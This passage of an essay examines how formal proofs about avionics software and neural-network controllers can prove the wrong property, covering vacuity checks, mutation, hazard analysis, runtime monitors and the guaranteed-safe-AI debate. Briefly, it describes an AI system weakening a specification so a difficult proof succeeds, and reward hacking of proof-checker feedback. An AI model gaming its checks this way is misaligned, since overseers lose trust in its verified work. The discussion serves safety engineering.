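An engineer could repair the oven's requirements by making Start work only when the door is closed, or by assuming that nobody presses Start with the door open. Both repairs pass the check, although the assumption is false in any real kitchen. The check also can't find a missing requirement. If the engineer deletes the requirement about the door, the remaining one is realisable, and a shorter list is generally easier to satisfy.

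### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

An oven that never cooks also satisfies the safety property. If a programmer mistypes the start condition so that it requires a negative cooking time, the oven never starts cooking, and the proof succeeds without any test of the door.

A vacuity check looks for such proofs by changing part of a property that the design satisfies and trying the proof again. For the oven, the tool tries to prove "the oven never cooks". If the proof succeeds, the original proof was vacuous. If it fails, the tool returns a run in which the oven cooks, for the engineer to inspect.

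This check would have caught the slip in Dordowsky's printed formula for the helicopter temperature sensor, where the added condition refers to the status after the function has run instead of before. When the sensor is too cold, the two versions of the condition work out as follows:

| Status before | Status after | Idle afterwards (as printed) | Idle before (as presumably meant) |
|---|---|---|---|
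| idle | too cold | false | true |
| anything else | unchanged, so not idle | false | false |

The printed condition is false in both rows, so the proof succeeds whatever the formula requires after it. It would still succeed if an engineer replaced "then the status is too cold" with "then the status is too hot". With the intended condition, the proof would check the code's behavior in the top row.

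The network that always turns left would also fail a vacuity check. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. Without that condition, the property forbids "clear of conflict" in every situation, and the always-left network still satisfies it. The real networks do not, because they issue "clear of conflict" when no aircraft is a threat. But a network that issued "clear of conflict" only for intruders behind the aircraft, and turned left otherwise, would pass the check and could still cause collisions.

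A vacuity check would not have helped with the A320's spoilers. Both shock absorbers compress on most landings, so the condition regularly comes true.

### Breaking the design on purpose

Mutation tests the properties by changing the design. The engineer starts with a design that satisfies all its properties. A tool then makes small changes to the design, one at a time, and tries the proofs again after each change. If every property still holds, none of them constrains the part that changed.

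| Change to the corrected oven | Does "cooking → door closed" still hold? |
|---|---|
| Counting down takes priority over suspending. | no |
| The oven ignores Clear while cooking. | yes |
| The timer counts up instead of down. | yes |
| Start does nothing. | yes |

The last three changes break the oven without violating its only property. Each points to a missing requirement, for example that the oven must stop when the time runs out. A person still has to review the results, because some changes are harmless.

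In the 1990s, the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins took part in a small experiment of this kind, described in Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*. Two subtle errors were planted in the microcode of the AAMP5, an avionics processor, before researchers at SRI tried to prove it correct, and the proofs exposed both.

Mutation gives a rough measure of how thoroughly a set of properties covers a design, much as structural coverage does for tests. Miller and colleagues saw a need for such measures in 2010. They had found that checking a few properties reveals errors and checking more reveals further errors, but they knew of no criterion for when to stop.

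Properties can be wrong even when they get a perfect mutation score. If an engineer copies the A320's spoiler formula from the design and uses it as the property, any change to the spoilers' behaviour makes the proof fail, but the formula still keeps the spoilers down in the Warsaw landing.

### Starting from the accident

Hazard analysis can find requirements that are missing from both the design and the properties. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to extend an airliner's ground spoilers, the results might be:

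| How the command could be unsafe | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed. | The wings keep supporting the aircraft, and the wheels brake poorly. |
| It comes when it should not. | The spoilers extend in flight. |
| It comes too early or too late. | The aircraft uses up runway before the spoilers extend. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long. | The spoilers retract while the aircraft is still rolling fast. |

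Each row leads to a safety requirement. The analysts then look for ways each case could arise, including false or misleading feedback. For the late command, they would ask how the software could treat an aircraft on the runway as airborne. Someone who knows about crosswind landings might answer that one wheel can touch down long before the other.

STPA produces requirements and accident scenarios in ordinary language. It can reveal a requirement everyone had overlooked, but it does not check the formula an engineer later writes. It also cannot show that the analysts have thought of every scenario, and the Warsaw scenario is much easier to think of after the accident.

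Other kinds of hazard analysis can supply formal properties too. Starting with traditional safety analysis, Tribble, Miller and Lempia identified the safety properties a flight guidance system should have, then formally verified that a model of the system's requirements had them.

### English with fixed rules

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) deals with errors in translating English into mathematics. The engineer writes each requirement in restricted English, with slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. FRET gives every permitted sentence one exact meaning. It shows that meaning in an explanation and a diagram, and produces a formula for other tools to check.

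For the smoke warning, an engineer might write:

*When smoke_confirmed, the warning_software shall immediately satisfy warning_on.*

In FRET, "when" refers to the moment a condition becomes true. If smoke is present from second 10 to second 300, software that turns the warning on at second 10 and off at second 11 meets a requirement for a warning "when" smoke is present. "Whenever" would require the warning for as long as smoke is present. The diagrams show this difference, which an ordinary reader could easily miss from the words alone.

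The same language can express some requirements on systems with learned components. Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft, using camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. An engineer can require that the actual distance never exceeds five metres. Distance is a physical quantity, so this requirement makes sense however the network arrives at its estimate.

A runway detector is harder to specify. FRET would accept "whenever runway_visible, the detector shall immediately satisfy runway_reported" and turn it into an exact formula. But runway_visible is only a true-or-false variable, and its name makes it easy to overlook that the formula doesn't define a runway.

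### What Rockwell Collins found

Experience at Rockwell Collins suggests how much these efforts can achieve in practice. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues studied the mode logic of a flight guidance system, the part that determines whether the system is, for example, following a heading or approaching a runway. The system was not a real product, but the team designed it to be typical in size and complexity.

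The team wrote the requirements as English sentences with "shall", built an executable model, and translated all 281 sentences into formulas by hand. Building the model had already led them to reorganise many sentences and correct some that were wrong. A model checker then checked all the formulas in less than an hour and revealed more errors in both the requirements and the model.

One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode if it is not already selected. The model checker found two exceptions. Another event could arrive at the same moment and take priority, and the standby half of the dual system ignored the switch. The team added both exceptions to the requirement.

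Simultaneous events also caused errors in the model. Twenty-one relevant inputs could change in a single step, and some combinations put the model into an unsafe state. The team ranked the events by priority and checked the properties again.

Failed proofs also revealed pilot inputs that the system ignored. The team tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always turns the guidance cues on or off. The proof failed because the system ignores the switch if the cues are on and the aircraft is flying too fast. The proof succeeded once the team added this exception to the theorem.

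Writing the exception down helps, because a pilot or safety engineer can now question it. But the second proof does not show that ignoring the switch is right. A team that adds an exception after every failed proof may end up with requirements that describe the design, including its mistakes.

Miller and colleagues and Miller report results for products and for software under development:

| System | Properties | Errors found | Where the errors were |
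|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance mode logic | 281 | no total given | requirements and model |
| FCS 5000, mode logic for business and regional jets | not stated | 26, of which the model checker found 17 | an early version of the mode logic |
| ADGS-2100, cockpit display manager | 563 | 98 | early versions of the model |
| Redundancy management for an unmanned aircraft | 62 | 12 | see below |
| Effector blender for an unmanned aircraft | limits on six commands | 5 | design logic |

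The display manager decides which information appears on which cockpit screen, including after a component fails. Its largest part had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states, far too many to test. By the end of the project, its developers were checking the properties after every design change.

The redundancy management study has the most detailed breakdown of errors. Two of the twelve were in the requirements, which were then changed. Six were faults that Lockheed Martin, the developer, considered too minor to affect flight safety. Three concerned requirements that the software did not yet implement, and one was redundant.

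A separate team tested the redundancy software against the same requirements and found no errors. The comparison is weak because the testing was not comprehensive. The two accounts also disagree about how long it took. Miller and colleagues write that the testers spent "almost half as much time" as the model-checking team, while Miller writes "almost half again as much time", which would be about three times the first figure.

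The AAMP5 processor project gives clearer evidence that writing a specification can be useful in itself. While writing the formal specification, the team asked the processor's developers about ambiguities in the informal one, which exposed two real errors in the microcode. The proofs then found the two planted errors and no others. The specifications took about 2,270 hours to write and review, and the proofs for eleven instructions took about 800 hours.

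Formalising a requirement can also hide a gap, as it did for the effector blender, which calculates the commands for the aircraft's six control surfaces. The blender's requirements described its behaviour together with the aircraft's, which the model checker could not handle. After consulting the designers, the team checked instead that each command stays within calculated limits. They found five errors, but a blender could pass this check and still steer the aircraft the wrong way. The team had also converted the floating-point numbers to integers, which lost precision and made the analysis unsound, so it could find errors but could not prove that none remained.

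For another processor, the AAMP7G, the property was that data in one partition can depend only on partitions that are allowed to interact with it. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency reviewed whether this was the right theorem before they compared the formal model with the microcode line by line.

Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins also led the work on NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which was meant to illustrate the methods on a dual-channel flight guidance system, not to measure how many errors each one finds.

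The error counts above come from the company and its partners, who also developed many of the tools. The counts include only errors that the methods found, mostly in early versions, and not those that remained. They are good evidence that formalising requirements exposes mistakes, but weak evidence about how often a wrong property survives.

### Specifications written by AI

Language models can write both programs and formal specifications. An engineer judging such a specification can use tools to check automatically whether it compiles and, often, whether a program provably meets it. The engineer also has to ask whether it expresses what people wanted, which tools can't check automatically.

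One way to approach the third question is to test the specification on examples with known answers. The earlier requirement was to sort an array in ascending order, so the correct output for the input (2, 1, 2) is (1, 2, 2). A good specification accepts that output and rejects all others.

| Specification | Accepts (1, 2, 2)? | Rejects (0, 0, 0)? | Rejects (1, 1, 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No element is larger than the next. | yes | no | no |
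| The same, and the same numbers appear in input and output. | yes | yes | no |
| The same, and each number appears equally often in both. | yes | yes | yes |
| Every element is smaller than the next, and each number appears equally often in both. | no | yes | yes |

All four specifications can compile, and a correct sorting program provably meets the first three. A benchmark that counted only successful proofs would score those three equally, although two of them also accept wrong outputs. The fourth is too strict because no program can satisfy it for this input.

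Such tests need someone to supply the right answers, so they can't reveal a misunderstanding that the examples share. If the examples for the A320's spoilers include only landings on both wheels, a specification can pass all of them and still be wrong for a one-sided landing like the one at Warsaw.

The risk of a wrong or missing property is greater if the same AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof. The system can then weaken the specification to make a difficult proof succeed, and a proof checker would still accept the proof. Developers can reduce this risk by finalizing the specification before the system starts on the program, and by having a person review any later change to the specification.

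### Switching to a fallback

All these methods can miss errors, so engineers may also try to limit the harm from those that remain. A runtime monitor checks a safety property during operation and switches control to a simpler fallback when necessary.

Suppose a neural controller flies a drone that must stay inside a fenced area. The drone flies at up to 15 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs

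15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks the position twice a second, the drone can travel another 7.5 metres between checks. The switching rule is therefore:

- If the fence is more than 45 metres ahead, the drone follows the network.
- Otherwise, it brakes.

A monitor that waited until the drone crossed the fence would detect the violation too late to prevent it. The rule has to keep the drone in situations from which the fallback still works.

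An engineer can prove that a monitor's rule keeps a drone inside a fence without proving anything about the neural network that controls the drone. This makes monitors attractive for neural controllers, which may be too large to verify and may have no useful formal specification.

But the proof depends on the braking figure and the position readings. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 56 metres to stop and overshoots the fence by at least 11 metres. The monitor also does nothing to keep the drone away from a crowded playground inside the fence, because the written property only covers the fence.

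Some systems also lack a safe fallback. An airliner on a collision course can't stop and hover, as a drone often can. A monitor for a runway detector needs another source for the runway's location, such as a satellite position and a map.

### Why a simple monitor can multiply reliability

Rushby recommends monitors to protect against wrong software requirements. A monitor checks the safety requirements of the whole system, which are higher-level than the software requirements. When it raises an alarm, other systems ignore the output of the component it monitors, so a malfunction becomes a loss of function, which is often less dangerous.

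A monitor could have switched off MCAS on the 737 MAX whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10°, as they did on both accident flights. The aircraft would have lost a function that it rarely needs. A monitor that used only the faulty sensor would not have helped.

Suppose a component and its monitor each fail on one landing in a thousand. Both may fail on the same difficult landings, so the chance that both fail can be as high as one in a thousand. It is one in a million only if the failures are independent.

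Rushby avoids this problem by using the probability that the monitor is perfect, as in the earlier bound for a single program. A monitor that is perfect never fails, however difficult the landing. The relevant independence therefore holds, and

P(both fail) ≤ P(component fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

Invented values of 10⁻⁴ for the component and 10⁻³ for the monitor give a result of 10⁻⁷. A high probability of perfection is plausible only if the monitor is simple. For example, a rule that fuel must not unbalance the aircraft is much easier to state and check than all the rules for pumping fuel between tanks.

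The monitor also enforces a written property, which may be wrong. The formula allows for this, since "perfect" means perfect relative to what the requirement should have been, so a proof of the monitor's code can't justify the value of 10⁻³. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor's requirement is wrong, the bound is no better than 10⁻⁶, even if the code is flawless.

The component and its monitor may also share a misunderstanding. If the engineers who wrote the component's requirements wrongly believed that both wheels always touch down together, they could easily build that belief into the monitor. An assessor who discovered the mistake in one would have to lower their confidence in the other. Rushby notes that a full treatment of the single-program bound has to justify separating one's beliefs about the two probabilities. This is a reason to have different people derive the monitor's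 requirement directly from the hazards.

False alarms are another drawback of monitors, as Rushby acknowledges. The lock on the A320's spoilers and reversers worked much like a monitor, since it blocked the pilots' command whenever its written condition for a landing was false. At Warsaw, it kept the spoilers from deploying when the aircraft needed them.

### Safety nets

A safety net corrects a network's known errors instead of checking a safety property in flight. For example, Christensen and colleagues added small correction tables to HCAS and VCAS networks.

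They trained the networks on every grid point of the original lookup tables, then checked them at the same points to find the advisories that needed correcting. In flight, the system would:

1. Round the current situation to the nearest grid point.
2. Look for that point in the correction table.
3. Use the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise run the network.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
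| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The percentages imply about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. For comparison, the flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues cite has 512 MB of memory, and ACAS X updates its advisory about once a second.

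A less accurate network needs a larger correction table, but the guarantee still holds. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach meets several of EASA's objectives better than statistical methods can. The generalisation bound that EASA asks for is zero because they checked every valid grid point.

That guarantee covers only the grid points. HCAS has grid points at 7,000 and 9,000 feet, so it rounds an intruder's distance of 7,900 feet down to 7,000. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at the system's fixed speed of 200 feet per second, take more than two seconds to cover those 900 feet. The original systems interpolate between grid points instead of rounding. For an earlier ACAS Xu safety net, other researchers verified whole regions between the grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time τ.

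Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, roughly 20,000 times as many as the HCAS grid.

A safety net preserves any mistakes in the original lookup table, and it can also override the network where departing from the table happens to give a better result. In the two ACAS Xu encounters described earlier, the aircraft was better off following the network than the table. A safety net built from that table would replace the network's advisory with the table's at every grid point where the two differed.

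### Which errors each method can catch

| Method | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | requirements that contradict each other in every history | requirements that conflict only for some inputs |
| Realisability check | inputs for which no controller can meet all the requirements | missing requirements and false assumptions |
| Vacuity check | a property whose condition never occurs or makes no difference | a condition that occurs but is wrong |
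| Mutation | parts of the design that no property constrains | a property that repeats a mistake in the design |
| STPA | missing requirements and misleading feedback | scenarios nobody thinks of, and errors in later formulas |
| FRET | ambiguous wording and mistranslated timing | a precise requirement that is wrong, or an undefined variable |
| Model checking against requirements | disagreements between requirements and design | mistakes that both share |
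| Tests of a specification on examples | formulas that accept wrong answers or reject right ones | situations missing from the examples |
| Runtime monitor | violations of its written property, whatever their cause | hazards outside that property, and faults in sensors it relies on |
| Safety net | differences between a network and its lookup table at grid points | errors in the table, and behaviour between grid points |

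## Where the comparison with avionics software holds and where it breaks down

A proof establishes only the property in its formula, and this is as true of trained neural controllers as of hand-written avionics software. Code that provably followed the A320's spoiler formula would still have kept the spoilers down at Warsaw. The always-left network provably has property 3 and still turns into an intruder's path.

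The specification gap depends only on the formal property and the intended one. If engineers prove the same formula for a program and a network, the gap contains the same behaviours for both. The two can still differ in how likely they are to show one of those behaviours, and in how likely anyone is to notice before the aircraft flies.

In the smoke-warning table, suppose the only formal property is that the fire warning goes on when both sensors report smoke. The warning can then be on or off in each of the other five rows, so 2⁵ = 32 behaviours satisfy the property. Only one is right in every row, and the other 31 are in the specification gap. A programmer who knows what a smoke detector is for will probably write the right one, though a careless programmer may copy the wrong row. Suppose instead that an algorithm trains a network on recordings from flights in which no sensor failed. The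 recordings determine the output in the three rows without a failed sensor. In the other three rows, the output is whatever the weights happen to compute, and only one of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations of outputs is right.

A neural-network controller whose weights no longer change, run on the same computer, gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Zietsman (2026) argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because such systems are non-deterministic. This common reason for rejecting the comparison with avionics software applies to a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, but not to these controllers.

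### Why a network may be more likely to fall into the gap

Conventional software has readable low-level requirements between its high-level requirements and its code, but a neural network has nothing comparable. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to trace the values of a network's weights to the functions it performs. They let the trained network serve as the low-level requirements, even though nobody can review it as text or match tests to its parts. This works at Level D, where the DO-178C objectives for low-level requirements don't apply.

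Without low-level requirements, engineers have one fewer chance to notice a mistake. When the programmer of the smoke warning added lines that shut off the ventilation, those lines needed a derived requirement, and the safety assessors would have heard about it. If a network learned to shut off the ventilation, it would contain no such lines, so no one would write the requirement. However, nobody has measured how many unsafe behaviours the review of low-level requirements catches. Rushby also suspects that most problems arise above that level, in a step that projects with networks have too.

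The evidence is clearer for code coverage, since a single random input executed 100% of a network's code in an experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues cite. The dataflow check in DO-333 doesn't help much either, because every output of a fully connected network normally depends on every input, so there is no unexpected dependency to find. But losing coverage analysis matters less than it may seem, because it would not have found the fault in the A320's spoiler logic.

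Programmers also fill in what the requirements leave out. In Dordowsky's helicopter study, the code did what everyone had assumed, even where the requirements did not specify it. A training algorithm can use such an assumption only if the data or the rewards reflect it.

The collision-avoidance networks are the best evidence that this matters. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the networks turned the aircraft into the path of an intruder that would otherwise have passed well clear, and none of the ten written properties applied at any point. A programmer would probably not write such a rule on purpose, but the example doesn't prove that training caused the turn, because the original lookup table might have given the same advisories.

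The FAA's working terminology could obscure such faults. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the agency uses "intended behavior" for a model's output on any input within its operational design domain, and "unintended behavior" for its output on any input outside that domain. Under a literal reading of these definitions, turning into an intruder's path is intended behaviour if the encounter is within the domain. The FAA also wants a measurement of how closely outputs match the expected ones, which would expose the fault if the data included that encounter with the correct output.

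Training a network to satisfy a property can make the specification gap worse. Developers can add a penalty for violating the property, as the Vehicle language allows, but the training algorithm may reduce the penalty without making the network safer, whereas a programmer asked to fix the violation might question the requirement. Property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks requires "clear of conflict" to score 1,500 or less when the intruder is distant and much slower. Suppose a network gives it 1,600 and gives "strong left" 1,550, so that it orders an unnecessary turn. Subtracting 200 from all five scores lowers "clear of conflict" to 1,400, which meets the requirement in this situation, but "strong left" still has the lowest score, so the network still orders the turn.

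*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites both experiments and mathematical work on AI systems that meet a specification in ways their designers did not intend. The aviation studies provide weaker evidence of this problem. When Airbus trained its structural-load networks for stability, some became stable but inaccurate, and engineers noticed. None of the aviation studies reports a controller that learned to satisfy a safety property in a dangerous way. Teuber and colleagues had a good result when they retrained their car controller against a rule, but a theorem had already linked that rule to avoiding crashes.

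### Why some networks have a smaller gap

When a neural network replaces a table or a slow algorithm, the original gives engineers a complete description of what the network should output, which they rarely have for a conventional program. They can compare the network with the original at every grid point, as Christensen and colleagues did for HCAS and VCAS, or on as many simulated flights as they like.

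Collins Aerospace chose such a case for its first application to the FAA. Its network recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has approved an issue paper for this function at Level D. An issue paper settles how an applicant may show compliance on a new kind of question.

When a neural network can be compared against a reference, most of the remaining specification gap lies in the reference itself. A network that perfectly copied the ACAS X tables Jeannin and colleagues examined would have reproduced every advisory that broke their rule. But engineers can examine a reference table or algorithm separately, with methods that don't depend on neural networks.

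According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, aviation wants machine learning because it can perform some existing functions more efficiently and can perform others that conventional engineering can't readily provide, such as perception in poor visibility. An existing function can serve as the reference for a more efficient version of it, but a runway detector has no such reference and is also the kind of network for which engineers find it hardest to write properties.

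The collision-avoidance networks are also small, so proofs about them take little computing time. With the best tools in VNN-COMP 2026, one computer could recheck all the ACAS Xu problems in at most about six hours.

Fast rechecking matters more for a network than for a program because retraining can change every weight. A programmer who edits the ventilation lines may be able to show that the smoke warning is unaffected, but someone who retrains a network has to prove every property again, as Teuber and colleagues did for their car controller.

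But properties can be rechecked with little effort in avionics software as well as in neural networks. The developers of the ADGS-2100 display manager checked theirs after every design change. Rechecking also doesn't help if a property was wrong to begin with, because the same wrong property passes again each time.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The specification gap is also central to a wider dispute about whether proofs could make advanced AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal "guaranteed safe AI". Their seventeen authors include Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in systems whose failure would be as serious as an aircraft's, particularly when attackers search for the failures that testers missed. A guaranteed safe system would have three components:

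- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a tool that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or that bounds the probability of a violation.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model is E and the safety specification is the goal, G. The AI system has to meet a specification S that, together with E, implies G. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues for climb and descend advisories already has this form, with an environment limited to one intruder aircraft and a few equations of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to systems such as self-driving cars, household robots and medical advisers.

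They accept that the world model may be wrong and suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then the system should meet its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

An hour of one-second steps has n = 3,600. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is only 99.6% for each hour. To reach aviation's target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Observing the real system long enough to establish that figure would take about 100,000 years, much like the testing Rushby ruled out.

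Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that it is difficult to specify what an AI system should do "without leaving a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended". A measurable substitute for a vague idea such as harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. They rank specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything humans might want in every context. The ten ACAS Xu properties would be at about level 3, which consists of hand-written formulas for limited safety properties.

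Proponents of proofs about neural-network controllers suggest several ways to address the specification gap. Engineers can write conservative specifications, which exclude some safe behaviour to exclude all unsafe behaviour. Where they can't specify a component, they can specify the whole system. For example, they can require that a car avoid collisions without having to define what a pedestrian looks like to its camera. They can begin with narrow tasks, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. AI systems can also propose specifications, criticise them, and find situations in which two candidate specifications give different results.

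The A320 shows how that last idea could help. Suppose an engineer has the original spoiler formula and an alternative that requires only one compressed shock absorber instead of two. A tool comparing the two formulas would find that they disagree on six of the 32 input combinations. In all six, the crew has selected the spoilers, exactly one shock absorber is compressed, and the wheels are not both turning fast. One of the six describes the landing at Warsaw. The tool would have shown an engineer the dangerous case without anyone having to think of it. Someone would still have had to propose the alternative, and then decide whether an aircraft in that state is landing or about to climb away.

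Learning a specification from people's choices is another option, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that it is reliable yet. Several different goals can explain the same choices even with unlimited data, and the learned specification is usually another neural network that nobody can read. They also note that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do. The problem therefore remains unsolved, and rejecting proofs would not avoid it.

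### Objections to the proposal, and replies

Critics object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a world model good enough to turn such a proof into a guarantee about the physical world. No airliner or self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, which may be impossible to obtain for a human body or a society.

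Critics most often use biology as their example. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous would require predicting what it does in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Supporters reply that useful properties can be much simpler. A synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence that a biosafety authority has not digitally signed. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine checks the signature, without modelling any biology. The authority would still have to decide which sequences to sign, so the difficult part of the specification would move from the formula to a list that experts maintain. The proof would remain valid even if the experts signed a dangerous sequence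 by mistake and the machine made it.

The objection about human behaviour is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. Jeannin and colleagues did something like this for pilots. But the more behaviours the set includes, the less the system is allowed to do. In the earlier climb example, allowing for a pilot who first accelerates the wrong way meant the advisory never counted as safe in a typical encounter.

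Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, and DO-333 requires developers to justify theirs. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, as Boeing's were about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

Critics also ask how anyone would know that a machine in use matches the one in the proof. A synthesiser may have a manufacturing defect, and an online chatbot may not be the version its developer verified. Supporters propose tamper-detecting hardware. The objection is weaker for aircraft than for online services because avionics developers already control which software version they install and inspect the equipment that runs it.

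Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software but says it's no substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks verified tools would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Avionics can't show whether he is right, because aviation authorities can keep an unapproved system out of an airliner, and no authority has comparable control over AI in general.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

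The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to show that AI could work in safety-critical areas with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it. As of April 2025, nine British teams were to develop methods for such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

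Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA later shifted its applications towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round for systems that control physical processes, though teams already working on such systems could finish their projects.

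Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised programme plan from May 2026, that £18 million intended for machine learning has gone into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. By early December 2026, ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight cybersecurity projects with a total of £22 million.

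ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better security. The changes don't test whether people can specify what a physical system should do, but the newest projects are about software and hardware, where engineers can state many useful properties without modelling pilots or weather. Ammann cites the precedent of HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That is good evidence for proofs about security, but nobody proved that the helicopter would fly safely.

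The programme still covers neural controllers. One method it pursues uses certificates, which are mathematical functions whose existence implies that a system has a property. For example, if a function of the aircraft's state is zero in the desired state, positive everywhere else, and keeps falling towards zero during flight, then under suitable conditions the aircraft settles into that state. An AI system can search for such a function and a small program can check it, but the check does not show whether the desired state is the right one.

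Ammann expects that, as proofs get easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people state their goals and that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

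aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected to need years to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude did it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform they used, notes that this is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to do the same work, says that the result tells us nothing about mathematics but everything about what formalisation can now do, as reported in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

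Experts agree on what the theorem says, and Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. A program confirmed that the agents' statement matched Mathlib's, so the agents had clearly proved the right theorem. Without that check, a mistake in the statement could have gone unnoticed. For example, a version covering only values of n that are multiples of 4 would still have been true, but far easier to prove.

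There is no standard library of safety properties for controllers. Property 3, for example, applies only up to a distance of 1,800 feet. If the intended limit had been 18,000 feet and someone had dropped a zero, a program could not have found the mistake by comparing the formula with an agreed version.

In the AAMP5 processor project, proofs accounted for only about a quarter of the hours that engineers spent on specifications and proofs together, which gives a rough idea of how much work would remain if proofs took engineers no time. The project dates from the 1990s, and AI can now help write specifications too, but people would still have to review them.

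Better proof tools could shrink the gap by letting engineers prove more of what they originally wanted. Engineers have often replaced the property they wanted with one their tools could handle. Kirov and colleagues, for example, checked the bearing network only around individual test points, and Teuber and colleagues considered only intruders in level flight.

A theorem about aircraft motion, like the one by Jeannin and colleagues, is proved by a chain of mathematical arguments. The Fermat proof is evidence that AI may soon make it easy to prove such a theorem again for slower pilots or for intruders that turn. It doesn't show that proofs about large networks will become easy, because those consist mostly of bounds on an enormous number of cases.

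If proofs took little effort, it would also be easier to check the properties themselves. Vacuity checks and mutation repeat a proof many times with small changes, so they take less effort when each proof does. An engineer could prove a safety theorem under a dozen assumptions about pilots and see which ones it depends on.

But developers might also rely on proofs where they used to rely on tests. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack", meaning to score well without doing the job, because a proof has to cover all cases and tests cover only some. That is true if the specification is right, but a test can catch errors that a proof against a wrong specification misses. For example, the sorting program that writes only zeros would fail an ordinary test.
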